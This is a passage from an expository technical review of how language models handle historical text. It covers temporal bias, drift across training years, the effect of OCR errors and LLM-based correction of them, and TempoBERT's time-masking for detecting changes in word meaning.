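The year explains only about 1% to 5% of the variation in bias, so most errors have other causes. Those errors partly cancel out in an average, but the trend doesn't. Between the 1500s and the late 1800s, the mean bias rose by 0.6 to 1.0 points. A historian who used the models' answers to compare those periods would find a warming that came from the models. The sample for each of these periods had equal numbers of cold, neutral and warm months, so a change in the mix can't explain the rise. The twentieth-century passages, which also affect the slopes, were not balanced this way.

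Creanga and Dinu repeated the test on four of the models after removing four-digit years and phrases such as *Anno Domini*, and the slopes barely changed. They conclude that the models probably apply a present-day assumption of warmth rather than working out a passage's period and adjusting for it.

However, a fixed assumption of warmth doesn't fit the results very well. All six models were too cold, on average, in the 1500s, the 1600s and the 1700s. With equal numbers of cold and warm months, the correct values should average roughly zero, so the mean bias is roughly the model's mean answer. A fixed warm assumption could move that average above zero but not below it.

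The models' answers seem more likely to depend on signs of the period that remain when the dates are removed, such as spelling, vocabulary and style. Old-looking text would then get a colder answer and recent-looking text a warmer one. That would be a mistake on this sample, because each period before 1900 has the same mix of months. Sixteenth-century chroniclers may also have described cold more vividly, or used words such as *frost* differently, as Creanga and Dinu suggest. Giving the models the same report in old and modern spelling, or with a false date, would help separate these explanations.

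Many passages also contain little evidence about temperature, which leaves more room for assumptions. For example, Gemini rated a flood report from July 1983 about −1, while the historians rated that month +3.

The usual measures of accuracy can miss a trend like this. On the passages from 1900 to 2000, Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.32 with the historians' values, the same as those of a simple model based on word counts, but Gemini's average error was nearly twice as large (1.72 points against 0.90). Correlation can miss this difference because it ignores a constant offset.

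Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, describe a correction. An expert labels a random sample of the documents. Subtracting the model's average error on that sample from its average answer on the rest gives

$$\text{corrected average}=\bar m_{\text{rest}}-\left(\bar m_{\text{sample}}-\bar e_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of the model's answers and $\bar e$ is the average of the expert's. The result is unbiased however poor the model is, though a poor model makes it less precise. To compare centuries, a historian would need a random sample from each, because the error differs between them. In practice this may be more useful than finding out why the models are biased.

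### Why studies disagree about the damage

Studies of gaps of a few years between training and test text have found mixed results. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained one left-to-right model on text up to September 2017, and another on the same amount of text, including some from 2018 and 2019. They tested both on other documents from those two years. The model trained only on the older text had 6% higher perplexity on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap widened month by month, and it widened just as fast for a model with 60% more parameters.

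Predictions worsened most for names and numbers. Words that were new or had suddenly become common, such as *Novichok*, had a perplexity of 110, compared with 22 for all words. Their perplexity was 695 the first time they appeared in a document but 76 the second time, if the first appearance was still within the model's context. Copying from earlier text should also make a repeated obsolete word easier to predict, although it wouldn't supply the word's meaning.

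Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether the gap affected question answering. Models trained on older text did much worse at naming who held a government office in 2019. But when each question came with a news article containing the answer, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on articles from 2009 as one trained up to the end of 2009.

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, tested GPT-2, a left-to-right model from 2019, on eight tasks. Over five years, the drop in F1 score (out of 100) ranged from about 1 point for predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews to about 40 for predicting the party of American politicians from their tweets. On tweets from 2020, a model trained on labelled tweets from 2020 scored 78.0, while one trained on tweets from 2015 scored 48.4. The drop was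 as severe in the other direction, with the 2020 model scoring 45.8 on tweets from 2015.

Continued pretraining on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised the score from 48.4 to only 50.8. Continued pretraining helped more on a task using scientific abstracts, where a model trained on labels from 1980–1999 improved from 57.2 to 66.8 on abstracts from 2010–2016. But continued pretraining on abstracts from 1980–1999 gave almost the same score, 66.4, so most of the gain evidently came from training on more scientific writing, whatever its date.

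Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, found less damage. They chose four tasks in which the right answer doesn't depend on when somebody asks, and trained on one period at a time. The table gives F1 scores for RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT:

| Task and period | Early training, early test | Early training, late test | Late training, late test |
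|---|---|---|---|
| Names in tweets, 2014–2019 | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Restoring capital letters in news, 1987–2004 | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Sentiment of product reviews, 2001–2018 | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Section of a newspaper, 1987–2004 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

Comparing the first two columns of scores shows whether a model gets worse as its test text gets newer. On tweets and reviews, the model did better on the newer text. Comparing the last two columns shows whether newer training data helps, which it did on every task. The first comparison also depends on how hard each test set is. For instance, Twitter raised its length limit in 2017, so later tweets are longer and contain more names.

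Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the researchers compared. Luu and colleagues tested models with different training years on the same test set, as in the last two columns, and Lazaridou and colleagues did much the same with perplexity. In all three studies, newer training data usually helps on that comparison.

The tasks explain most of the remaining difference. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts all of the text, including every new name and number, but a sentiment classifier can rely on words like *excellent*, which change slowly. Predicting a politician's party is much less stable, because the issues and people that each party tweets about change. The balance of the labels also changed, from more than two Republican tweets for every Democratic one in 2015 to the reverse by 2020.

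Pretraining also protects a model against change over time. When Agarwal and Nenkova trained a model without pretraining, its score for finding names in tweets fell from 21.8 on the early test to 10.1 on the late one.

### From years to centuries

The rates of loss from these studies can't be extrapolated over centuries. Luu and colleagues estimated a loss of 7.7 points a year for politicians' tweets, which would reduce a perfect score to zero in 13 years. Their estimate for restaurant reviews, 0.26 points a year, would add up to 39 points over 150 years, but nothing suggests that the rate stays constant for that long.

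Over five years, mostly names, events and topics change, while over two centuries spelling, grammar and ordinary meanings change as well. The encouraging result for questions with an article attached may therefore not carry over to historical text, because it depends on the model being able to interpret the article. But a model trained before 2018 could not have learned about the events of 2019, whereas today's web text includes many Victorian novels and much writing about the nineteenth century, so a modern model's problem with 1860 is mostly that recent text outweighs the old.

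The broader pattern is more likely to hold because it appears at both scales: the damage depends heavily on the task. Ordinary BERT came within 0.03 of the adapted models on dictionary quotations from 1760–1850, while the modern Dutch models were 0.11 behind the specialist on the Dutch East India Company's archives. Anyone planning to use a model on old documents would learn more from a few hundred labelled examples of their task than from any estimate of loss per year.

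## How much of the loss comes from scanning errors?

The modern Dutch models' low scores on the East India Company's archives mix the effects of old language and transcription errors. It helps to split the total loss in two:

$$L_{\text{scanned old}} - L_{\text{clean modern}} = \left(L_{\text{scanned old}} - L_{\text{clean old}}\right) + \left(L_{\text{clean old}} - L_{\text{clean modern}}\right)$$

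The first difference on the right is the loss from scanning errors, and the second is the loss from the text's age. To measure the first, researchers need the same old text both as raw OCR and as a careful transcription. Studies that had both versions found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than half of a model's score, depending on the scan and the task.

### How the errors arise

OCR software identifies each letter mostly by its shape, and the letters on old pages are often unclear. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) attributes OCR errors to degraded paper and ink, unusual type, complex layouts and mixed languages. Many libraries also ran their OCR years or decades ago, with weaker software, and can't afford to repeat it for millions of pages.

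A sentence from an eighteenth-century book, which Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025) print in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, contains several kinds of error:

| Printed words | OCR output | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| picture | pi&ure | Type of the period often joined *c* and *t* in one piece, which looks like *&* |
| general scope | gneralfcope | A missed letter, a missed space, and a long s (ſ) read as *f* |
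| obvious | obvio',s | A faint or broken *u* |

Layout causes a different kind of error, as in the Crystal Palace advertisement. If the software misses the gap between two columns, for instance, the passage may make no sense even if every word is correct.

The usual measure is the character error rate (CER):

$$\mathrm{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra characters, and $N$ is the length of the correct text. Even a low CER can leave errors in many words. In Kanerva and colleagues' collection of 302,000 eighteenth-century pages, the CER was 7%, but 22% of the words contained an error.

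The error rate also counts all errors equally. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) contrasts *strategicallv*, which any reader can correct, with *ACFD* for *AGFD*, which changes an organisation's name with no visible sign of an error. A misread number can likewise change the meaning. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (Gómez Rey, Callejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system that named a Visigothic king as "Liuva 11" because OCR software had misread the numeral in "Liuva II".

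### What one wrong character does to a model

BERT has a single token for *picture*, and it learned that token's starting vector from many sentences about pictures. Its tokenizer always cuts at punctuation, so the scanning error *pi&ure* becomes at least three tokens, starting with *pi* and *&*. BERT learned the starting vectors for those two from unrelated text, such as mathematics and company names, so only the surrounding words can show that the passage mentions a picture.

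A scanning error also makes nearby words harder to predict, because the model uses the broken pieces as context. The earlier calculation for "God save the Queen", in which misreading *save* as *sare* raised perplexity to 39.8, left the other probabilities unchanged, but in practice they would probably fall too. If the probability of *the* fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and that of *Queen* from 0.4 to 0.1 (invented figures again), perplexity would reach 63.9, even though the scanner read both words correctly.

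### The first measurements

In *Quantifying the impact of dirty OCR on historical text analysis*, Hill and Hengchen (2019) compared the OCR text of books in *Eighteenth Century Collections Online* (ECCO), a collection of more than 180,000 scanned publications, with hand-typed versions of the same books. They ran four common analyses on both versions, including authorship attribution and topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur together. Most of the analyses worked well when OCR quality was above 80% and very poorly when it was below 70%.

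Van Strien, Beelen and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, tested more tasks on 30,509 newspaper articles, many from the *Sydney Morning Herald*, whose OCR text people had corrected by hand. They sorted the articles into four bands by how closely the OCR text matched the corrected text. For the first four rows below, they ran spaCy, a language-processing program, on both versions and checked how often its results agreed.

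| Measure | Best band (over 90% match) | Worst band (70% or less) |
|---|---|---|
| Names of people (F1) | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Names of countries, cities and other places (F1) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Grammatical links between adjacent words | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Grammatical links across more than five words | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Articles that a search finds, relative to corrected text | 85% | 43% |
| Articles assigned to the matching topic | 42% | 20% |

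(The search percentages follow from the differences in hits that van Strien and colleagues report.)

The figures for grammatical links show that scanning errors also affect the parsing of the words around them. Van Strien and colleagues scored only words that they could match between the two versions, which excluded the most garbled ones. Yet long-distance links almost disappeared in the worst band, presumably because errors in between disrupted the parsing. A single wrong character sometimes made spaCy split one sentence into two.

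In the topic models, more than half of the articles were assigned to a different topic, even in the best band. This result is harder to interpret because topic models also vary between runs on identical text, and van Strien and colleagues don't report how much theirs varied. The models built from raw OCR had slightly better perplexity than those built from corrected text, so anyone relying on perplexity would have missed the change.

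The KB Lab, at the national library of the Netherlands, however, found that raw OCR did not generally harm topic modelling or document classification in Dutch collections, and sometimes gave better results. That is plausible for classification, because a long article about shipping contains many words that reveal its subject, so a classifier can still recognise it when some are misread. A search for one ship's name is more vulnerable, since it can miss the article if that name is misread.

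Scanning errors in the training text also matter. *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022) compared models trained on noisy and clean versions of text in four languages. The noisy-text models diverged further from the clean-text models as OCR quality fell. With little training text, simple word-vector models held up better than transformers, the type of model that includes BERT and GPT. Poor OCR also held back the pretraining of talkie, a much larger model trained only on period text.

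### Larger models still lose accuracy

Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, gave six openly available models questions about historical passages, each passage once as raw OCR and once corrected. There were about 60,000 questions, most of which a language model had written from the corrected text. These are the results for Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters:

| Language | Mean CER of raw OCR | Replies containing the answer, corrected text | Replies containing the answer, raw OCR |
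|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| French | 5.2% | 57.6% | 46.1% |
| German | 28.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |

Across the six models, raw OCR reduced this score by 8% to 15% in English and 19% to 22% in French. The German scores fell by about 60% or more, but they deserve little weight because native speakers rated the correctness of the German reference answers at only 1.6 out of 5, and the models did badly even on the corrected text.

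French lost more than English even though its error rate was about half as high, possibly because the French answers were longer (3.1 words on average against 2.1), giving more chances for a wrong letter to spoil the match. The English loss may also be understated. Most of the English questions came from American newspapers whose "corrected" text GPT-3.5 had produced, so the baseline probably contained errors too.

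Strict-match scoring treats an answer that copies a scanning error the same as one that misunderstands the passage. In one example, a model's answer named "Bürgermeistet Mousson" as the person who had read out a report, repeating the OCR's misspelling of *Bürgermeister* ("mayor"). A historian would understand the answer, but a strict match counts it as wrong.

Piryani and colleagues also compared types of error, using Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. Wrong letters did the most harm in English and French, while missing letters did more harm in German. However, an English passage had about 75 wrong characters on average and only about 12 errors in the deletion category, so a "high" level of wrong letters meant many more errors than a "high" level of missing ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show which type does more harm per error.

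Wu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models*, found larger losses on a different task. They asked models to extract every Latin passage from 724 pages of eighteenth-century books in ECCO. The scores are F1 for the extracted words:

| Model | Input | With raw OCR | With corrected OCR | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 72.3 | 87.0 | 14.7 |
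| Qwen3-14B | Text | 67.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text | 67.5 | 81.6 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | Text and page image | 74.6 | 84.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Text and page image | 79.2 | 84.3 | 5.1 |

A loss of 14 to 18 points is about as large as the gaps between good and mediocre models on this benchmark. But some of it probably comes from models copying OCR errors. Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 correct both the input text and the reference answers, so a model given raw OCR could find the right Latin, copy it with its errors, and lose points because the reference had been corrected. The scoring allowed one wrong letter in a five-letter word but none in a four-letter word.

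When the task was only to say whether a page contained any Latin, the text-only models lost 1 to 3 points. This suggests that they could still recognise Latin despite the scanning errors, but scores had little room to fall, since Latin appears on 82% of the pages and answering "yes" every time would score 90.

### Repairing the text with a language model

Modern language models are good at guessing words from context, so libraries can use one to correct OCR errors before using the text. Kanerva and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, and six open models. They asked each model to correct 200 English samples from ECCO and 200 samples from Finnish newspapers of 1836–1918.

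GPT-4o removed 58.1% of the character errors in English and 11.9% in Finnish. The best open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, removed 38.7% in English, but every open model tested made the Finnish text worse.

Much of the error correction depended on context. When Kanerva and colleagues cut long pages into segments, Gemma 2 removed 34.5% of the errors in the ten words before a cut but only 18.7% in the ten words after it, where it didn't have the preceding text. Supplying the previous segment, even uncorrected, raised the second figure to 33.7%.

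Newer systems do considerably better. In Ehrmann and colleagues' 2026 competition, four teams corrected scanning errors in English, French and German books and newspapers from the seventeenth to the twentieth century without seeing the page images. The preference score below is the share of passages a system improved minus the share it made worse.

| System | Character errors left | Preference score |
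|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.26% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on examples of correction | 1.76% | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek or Gemma 3, instructions only | 1.06% | 0.70 |
| Mistral Small 3, adapted to old text | 0.50% | 0.90 |

The winning team, from the French national library and the company Mistral AI, removed 78% of the errors. The team had continued pretraining its model on about 80 billion tokens of pre-1900 documents, plus other text in several languages, and then trained it on about 10,000 pairs of faulty and correct text. Even this specialised model needed an automatic check, which flagged suspicious corrections and made the model try again. The check flagged 42% of the outputs at first and 6% after the retries.

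These results come from fairly readable text, because Ehrmann and colleagues left out passages with a CER above 15%. Their scoring also ignored capital letters and punctuation, and the reference texts replaced the long s with an ordinary one, which suits a search engine better than a scholarly edition.

One way repair can do harm is over-correction, where the model changes words that were already right. On the cleanest German books, with 0.40% of characters wrong, the best system reduced the error rate by only 0.11 percentage points, compared with 4.64 points on the noisiest. Gómez Rey and colleagues tested thirteen ways of extracting text from modern Spanish scholarship and found that repairing accurate text with a language model often made it worse. A library would do better to repair only pages with many errors.

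Models can also invent text. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports a CER as low as 1.53% after correcting historical newspapers, but also reports that smaller models tended to add text instead of correcting it. Some additions are easy to remove, such as the list of changes that Llama 3.1 often appended. Before Kanerva and colleagues trimmed this commentary, the model's output scored 53.6% worse than the raw OCR. A fluent guess at a missing phrase is much harder to spot because it reads like the rest of the passage.

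The third risk is that the model silently modernises spelling. Llama listed "it's" to "its" as a correction several times, but writers of the period often spelled the possessive "it's", so the model had probably changed the author's spelling, not an OCR error. In their main results, Kanerva and colleagues disregarded certain spelling differences, such as ſ for *s* in English and *w* for *v* in Finnish. When they counted these as errors, GPT-4o's improvement fell from 58.1% to 34.9% in English, and in Finnish an improvement of 11.9% became a deterioration of 10.1%.

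Modernising spelling helps someone searching for "same" find "ſame", but it removes evidence that a historian of spelling needs. Borenstein (2024) argues in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* that researchers should not treat old language as noise to be removed. Modernising also deletes clues to a text's date that a later model may need.

Correcting scanning errors may not improve results on a later task, even when it lowers the error rate. Piryani and colleagues had Gemma 2 correct 83 English passages before answering 513 questions about them. The share of replies that exactly matched the right answer rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, but the share that contained it fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. On the human-corrected passages, the figures were 16.8% and 58.1%.

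### Reading the page image instead

Text-only repair can't recover what the original OCR failed to record, but a model that reads the page image can, because the image still shows the letters. *Reading the unreadable* compared Pixtral, an image-to-text model with 12 billion parameters, with four other OCR methods on nineteenth-century newspapers and periodicals. Pixtral's median character error rate was 1%, a fifth of the next-best method's.

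Models vary in how well they work from the page image alone. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 79.8 this way, slightly more than it did with the image and raw OCR together, while InternVL3-38B scored only 56.5.

Image-reading models also make errors that are harder to notice. Nguyen and Zang found that when a general image-reading model gets a letter wrong, the result is a real word far more often than chance would predict. Errors in older OCR software mostly produce non-words such as SUXTE, which a word-list check can catch. A page with 1% of its characters wrong may therefore be more misleading than that error rate suggests, especially if the wrong words are names.

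### Separating the scan from the date

Telling a model the date of a passage can't restore a lost character. In the *Tomahawk* advertisement, the nearby word "dining-rooms" might help a model correct SUXTE to SUITE, but the publication date of 1868 wouldn't. The competition's winner didn't use dates, and the one team that included them in its instructions produced French output with slightly more errors than the uncorrected text (1.85% against 1.76%). That team also used the smallest model, so its result is only weak evidence about the effect of dates.

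A text's date helps predict which scanning errors it contains. British printers stopped using the long s, which looks like an *f*, around 1800, so *fame* in an OCR text from 1780 is often a misread *same*, while in one from 1850 it is nearly always correct. A model trained on dated OCR text can learn this pattern. The date would then improve the model's predictions partly by helping it predict scanning errors, and a researcher might mistake this for better knowledge of eighteenth-century English.

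The same problem affects any study of old text, because date and scan quality are correlated. Older print tends to scan worse, and libraries often digitised different periods in different projects with different software. Suppose that a model's loss on a document depends on both:

$$\text{loss} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{age} + \gamma\,\text{CER} + \varepsilon$$

If the CER rises by $\delta$ for each extra century of age, a study that ignores scan quality will estimate the effect of a century as $\beta + \gamma\delta$ instead of $\beta$. Say a century of age adds 0.1 to the loss ($\beta$), each percentage point of CER adds 0.1 ($\gamma$), and texts a century older have four more points of CER ($\delta$). The study would estimate an effect of 0.5 per century, five times the true one.

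Van Strien and colleagues warn that scanning errors can distort word counts over time. If one decade's newspapers fell in their worst quality band and a later decade's in the best, a word that writers used equally often in both would seem to double in popularity, because a search misses many more articles in the worst band.

Beelen and van Strien adjusted for scan quality statistically when they related pseudo-perplexity to OCR quality. A more direct check is to hold the date fixed and change only the quality. *Semantic Understanding on OCR'd Literature Text* (Jiang et al., 2021) built a collection suited to this comparison to test how well BERT's embeddings withstand OCR noise. The collection matches 4,660 proofread English books with 19,049 OCR volumes, published between 1780 and 1993.

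*Quantifying the Impact of the ECCO Remediation Project* (Houghton, 2023) describes how the publisher Gale reissued the text of ECCO and the *Times* archive that year, using new OCR of the old scans. Anyone who kept the earlier text can compare the same pages, with the same dates, at two levels of quality. If giving a model the year helps equally with both versions, the benefit probably comes from the period's language and facts. If it helps less with the cleaner version, the year was partly a proxy for OCR noise.

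## How does time-masking work?

Time-masking puts the date of each training passage in front of its text and sometimes hides the date, so that the model has to predict it from the words. *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* (Rosin, Guy and Radinsky, 2022) introduced the method with TempoBERT, a version of BERT trained further on dated text. TempoBERT keeps BERT's design and adds only some tokens for the dates. Training took between half an hour and four hours on four consumer graphics cards.

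The procedure has six steps:

1. Start with a pretrained BERT and add a new token for each date. A date can be a year, a decade or a longer period.
2. Put the right time token in front of each passage, which can be up to 128 tokens long.
3. Select 15% of the ordinary tokens at random, BERT's usual rate.
4. Select the time token with a separate probability, $p_{TM}$.
5. Replace each selected token with a blank 80% of the time and with a random token 10% of the time, and leave it unchanged the other 10%. For a time token, the random replacement is another date.
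6. Train the model to predict the original of every selected token.

The 80-10-10 rule comes from BERT. Most text that people give the model after training has no blanks, so the model must also learn to represent visible words. The occasional wrong date probably also keeps the model from relying too heavily on the time token.

### Two predictions from one passage

Write $t$ for the date and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ for the words. If training hides word $i$ and leaves the date visible, the model estimates

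$$p(w_i \mid t, w_{-i})$$

Here $w_{-i}$ stands for every word in the passage except word $i$.

If training hides the date, the model estimates

$$p(t \mid w_1, \dots, w_n)$$

Training often hides several tokens at once, and the model predicts each one from the tokens that remain visible. The loss for a passage is the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the selected tokens.

These are the two factors in the earlier formula for undated text, $p(y \mid x) = \sum_m p(m \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, m)$. Ordinary BERT learns only the sum, while TempoBERT trains on both factors. When a user supplies the date, only the term for that date remains.

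Rosin and colleagues illustrate the method with *awful*, which changed its meaning from marvellous to disgusting. One of their example sentences, dated 1800, is "The mountains have an awful majesty". It could appear in training in any of these forms (the probabilities are invented):

| Input | Right answer | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800: The mountains have an ___ majesty | awful | 0.20 | 1.61 |
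| ___: The mountains have an awful majesty | 1800 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| ___: The mountains have an ___ majesty | 1800 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| (the same input) | awful | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 2020: The mountains have an awful majesty | 1800 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The first row strengthens the link between the 1800 token and the old use of *awful*. A passage dated 2020, such as "You look awful today", strengthens the link between the 2020 token and the modern use. In the third and fourth rows, the model has to predict the word without a date, so it can still process undated text.

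After training, the model can predict a missing word given a date, or predict the date of a text. In the illustration, it fills the gap in "He has an awful ___" with *presence* when the sentence follows the 1800 token and with *temper* when it follows the 2020 token.

### Why the date goes on the passage

The time token affects the other words through attention, the step in each of BERT's layers that adjusts a token's vector using the vectors around it. Rosin and Radinsky (2022), in *Temporal Attention for Language Models*, analyse what an extra token at the start does to this step. If the time token has position 0, the output for word $i$ is

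$$y_i = \alpha_{i0}v_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector calculated from token $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. The date contributes the first term, and its weight, $\alpha_{i0}$, can differ for every word, so the date can strongly affect the output for *awful* but hardly affect the output for *the*. The output at position 0 is also a weighted sum over the words, which lets the model predict a hidden date from them.

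Dating the passage takes only one new token per year, or 40 tokens for 40 years. Dating each word instead would require a separate version of every token for each year. BERT has about 30,000 tokens, so 40 years would require about 1.2 million versions. At 768 numbers per token, their starting vectors alone would need over eight times as many numbers as the whole of BERT. Most of those versions would also be too rare to learn well.

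The other common approach was to train a separate model for each period. *Learning Dynamic Contextualised Word Embeddings via Template-based Temporal Adaptation* (Tang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2022) argues that such models don't share what they learn about a word, which is a particular problem for words that are rare in any one period. If *barouche* occurs ten times in each of four decades, each separate model has ten examples, while a single model with a date input has 40. The single model can learn from all 40 that a barouche is a carriage, and needs the dates only to learn how the word's use changed.

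Comparing meanings across separate models is also awkward, because models trained independently can represent the same meaning with quite different numbers. Researchers have to align the models' vectors before comparing them, which isn't necessary with a single model.

### The data on changed words

Rosin and colleagues first tested TempoBERT on semantic change detection, the task of ranking words by how much their meanings changed between two periods. Their long-term data came from a competition described in *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020). The data is still used as a benchmark, for example in *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026).

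The English part compares American texts from 1810–1860 with texts from 1960–2010, about 6.5 million words from each period. For each of 37 target words, annotators read pairs of sentences and rated how closely the two uses were related, from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (identical). An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of sense $k$ in the earlier and later samples, and $m_k$ is their average, the change score is

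$$G(w) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}}$$

The score is 0 if each sense keeps the same share of uses and 1 if the two periods have no sense in common. In an example from Schlechtweg and colleagues, *cell* has 12 uses meaning a chamber, 18 meaning the biological unit and none meaning a phone in the earlier period. In the later period the counts are 4, 11 and 18, which gives a score of about 0.60. Among the real target words, *plane* scored 0.882 and *chairman* scored 0.

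The Latin part covers 40 words and compares their use in texts from before and after the start of the Christian era. The later period runs to the twenty-first century, so TempoBERT had a single time token for two thousand years of Latin. Latin has no native speakers, so one trained reader per word compared each use with dictionary definitions.

Both sets have weaknesses as a test of a model like BERT. For copyright reasons, the organisers reduced words to their dictionary forms and shuffled the sentences. They also removed the punctuation. In English, the change score has a 0.72 correlation with a word's number of senses, so a system could do well by detecting ambiguous words instead of changed ones.

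BERT-style models did badly in the competition itself. The best of them had an average correlation of 0.374 with the human ranking across four languages, compared with 0.527 for the best system using an older method with one vector per word. Schlechtweg and colleagues suspected that the altered text hurt the models' performance, and that pretraining had given them information from outside the two periods, which could hide real changes. A time token might help with the second problem.

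Rosin and colleagues studied short-term change using Reddit posts by Liverpool football fans from 2011–2013 and 2017. Members of the forum had judged whether each of 97 words had changed meaning. *Short-Term Meaning Shift* (2018), which introduced the data, describes how fans began to use *F5*, the key that reloads a web page, to express tension while waiting for good news. *Vans* became a running joke when the club was about to sign Virgil van Dijk.

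### Two ways to score a change

The first score, temporal-cosine, comes from *Leveraging Contextual Embeddings for Detecting Diachronic Semantic Shift* (2019) and works with any BERT-style model. Rosin and colleagues took up to 200 sentences containing the word from each period and averaged the word's vectors within each period. If the averages are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the score is

$$\text{temporal-cosine}(w) = 1 - \frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1\rVert\,\lVert e_2\rVert}$$

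The second score, time-diff, relies on TempoBERT's ability to predict dates. It puts a blank in place of the date in front of every sentence in the combined sample $S_w$. If the model gives the two periods probabilities $p_1(s)$ and $p_2(s)$ for sentence $s$, the score is

$$\text{time-diff}(w) = \frac{1}{|S_w|}\sum_{s \in S_w}\lvert p_1(s) - p_2(s)\rvert$$

The idea is that if a word's meaning hasn't changed, sentences containing it could come from either period. But the other words in a sentence can also reveal its date. Take three sentences with *chairman*, which didn't change (the sentences and probabilities are invented):

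| Sentence | $p_1$ (1810–1860) | $p_2$ (1960–2010) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chairman thereupon quitted the room | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| The chairman spoke | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| The chairman flew home by plane | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The average is 0.63, which would wrongly suggest a large change, because of *thereupon*, *quitted* and *plane*.

### Results on semantic change

The table gives correlations with the human scores. Pearson correlation compares the scores, and Spearman compares only how the words rank. The last column comes from *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024), which trained plain BERT further on the same texts without dates and scored it with temporal-cosine.

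| Data and correlation | TempoBERT, time-diff | TempoBERT, temporal-cosine | Best earlier method | BERT without dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool, Pearson | 0.637 | 0.371 | 0.490 | 0.414 |
| Liverpool, Spearman | 0.620 | 0.451 | 0.492 | 0.454 |
| English, Pearson | 0.208 | 0.538 | 0.566 | 0.483 |
| English, Spearman | 0.381 | 0.467 | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| Latin, Pearson | 0.385 | 0.485 | 0.458 | not tested |
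| Latin, Spearman | 0.425 | 0.512 | 0.496 | not tested |

TempoBERT clearly beat earlier methods only on the Liverpool data. With 97 words, its correlation of 0.637 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.74, and the best earlier method scored just below that interval. Even a version with 4% of the usual number of parameters reached 0.561. The English test has only 37 words, so the interval around TempoBERT's correlation of 0.538 is wider, roughly 0.26 to 0.73. TempoBERT beat the best earlier method there on one of the two correlation measures but not the other, and neither difference means much. The small gains in Latin don't mean much either.

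Rosin and colleagues also reported the better of the two scores for each dataset and tuned the training settings separately for each one. The competition supplied no labelled development data, so the comparison probably favours TempoBERT somewhat.

TempoBERT is no longer close to the best system for English. *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (2024) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.886 for XL-LEXEME, a model trained on human judgements of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. XL-LEXEME uses no dates. With the same scoring method, it reached only 0.231 in Latin, where TempoBERT had reached 0.512.

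### Why the gain was larger over a few years

Rosin and colleagues attribute the contrast between the datasets to writing style. A forum's style hardly changes over a few years, so a sentence is easy to date only if it contains something specific to its time, such as a new use of *F5*. Over two centuries, almost every sentence has an old or modern style, whether or not the target word has changed. This is the *chairman* problem, and it explains why time-diff fell from 0.637 on the Liverpool posts to 0.208 on the English texts. The problem also appears slightly in the short-term data, where TempoBERT wrongly gave high scores to about ten unchanged words but missed only one changed word.

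They also suggest that the time token is less valuable over long spans, because the model can already infer the period from the text. In the formula for an undated passage, if $p(m \mid x)$ is close to 1 for one period, the sum is already close to $p(y \mid x, m)$ for that period, so supplying the date changes little. Information theory sets an exact limit on how much the date can improve prediction.

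This argument is sound, but the results don't support it very well. In the two temporal-cosine columns, where the scoring method is the same, TempoBERT beat plain BERT by about 0.05 on two centuries of English but did slightly worse on the Liverpool posts, the opposite of what the argument predicts. The large short-term gain therefore came from time-diff rather than from better word vectors. The comparison is rough, because plain BERT distinguished capital letters and TempoBERT did not, and gaps this small are well within the uncertainty.

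### Dating sentences

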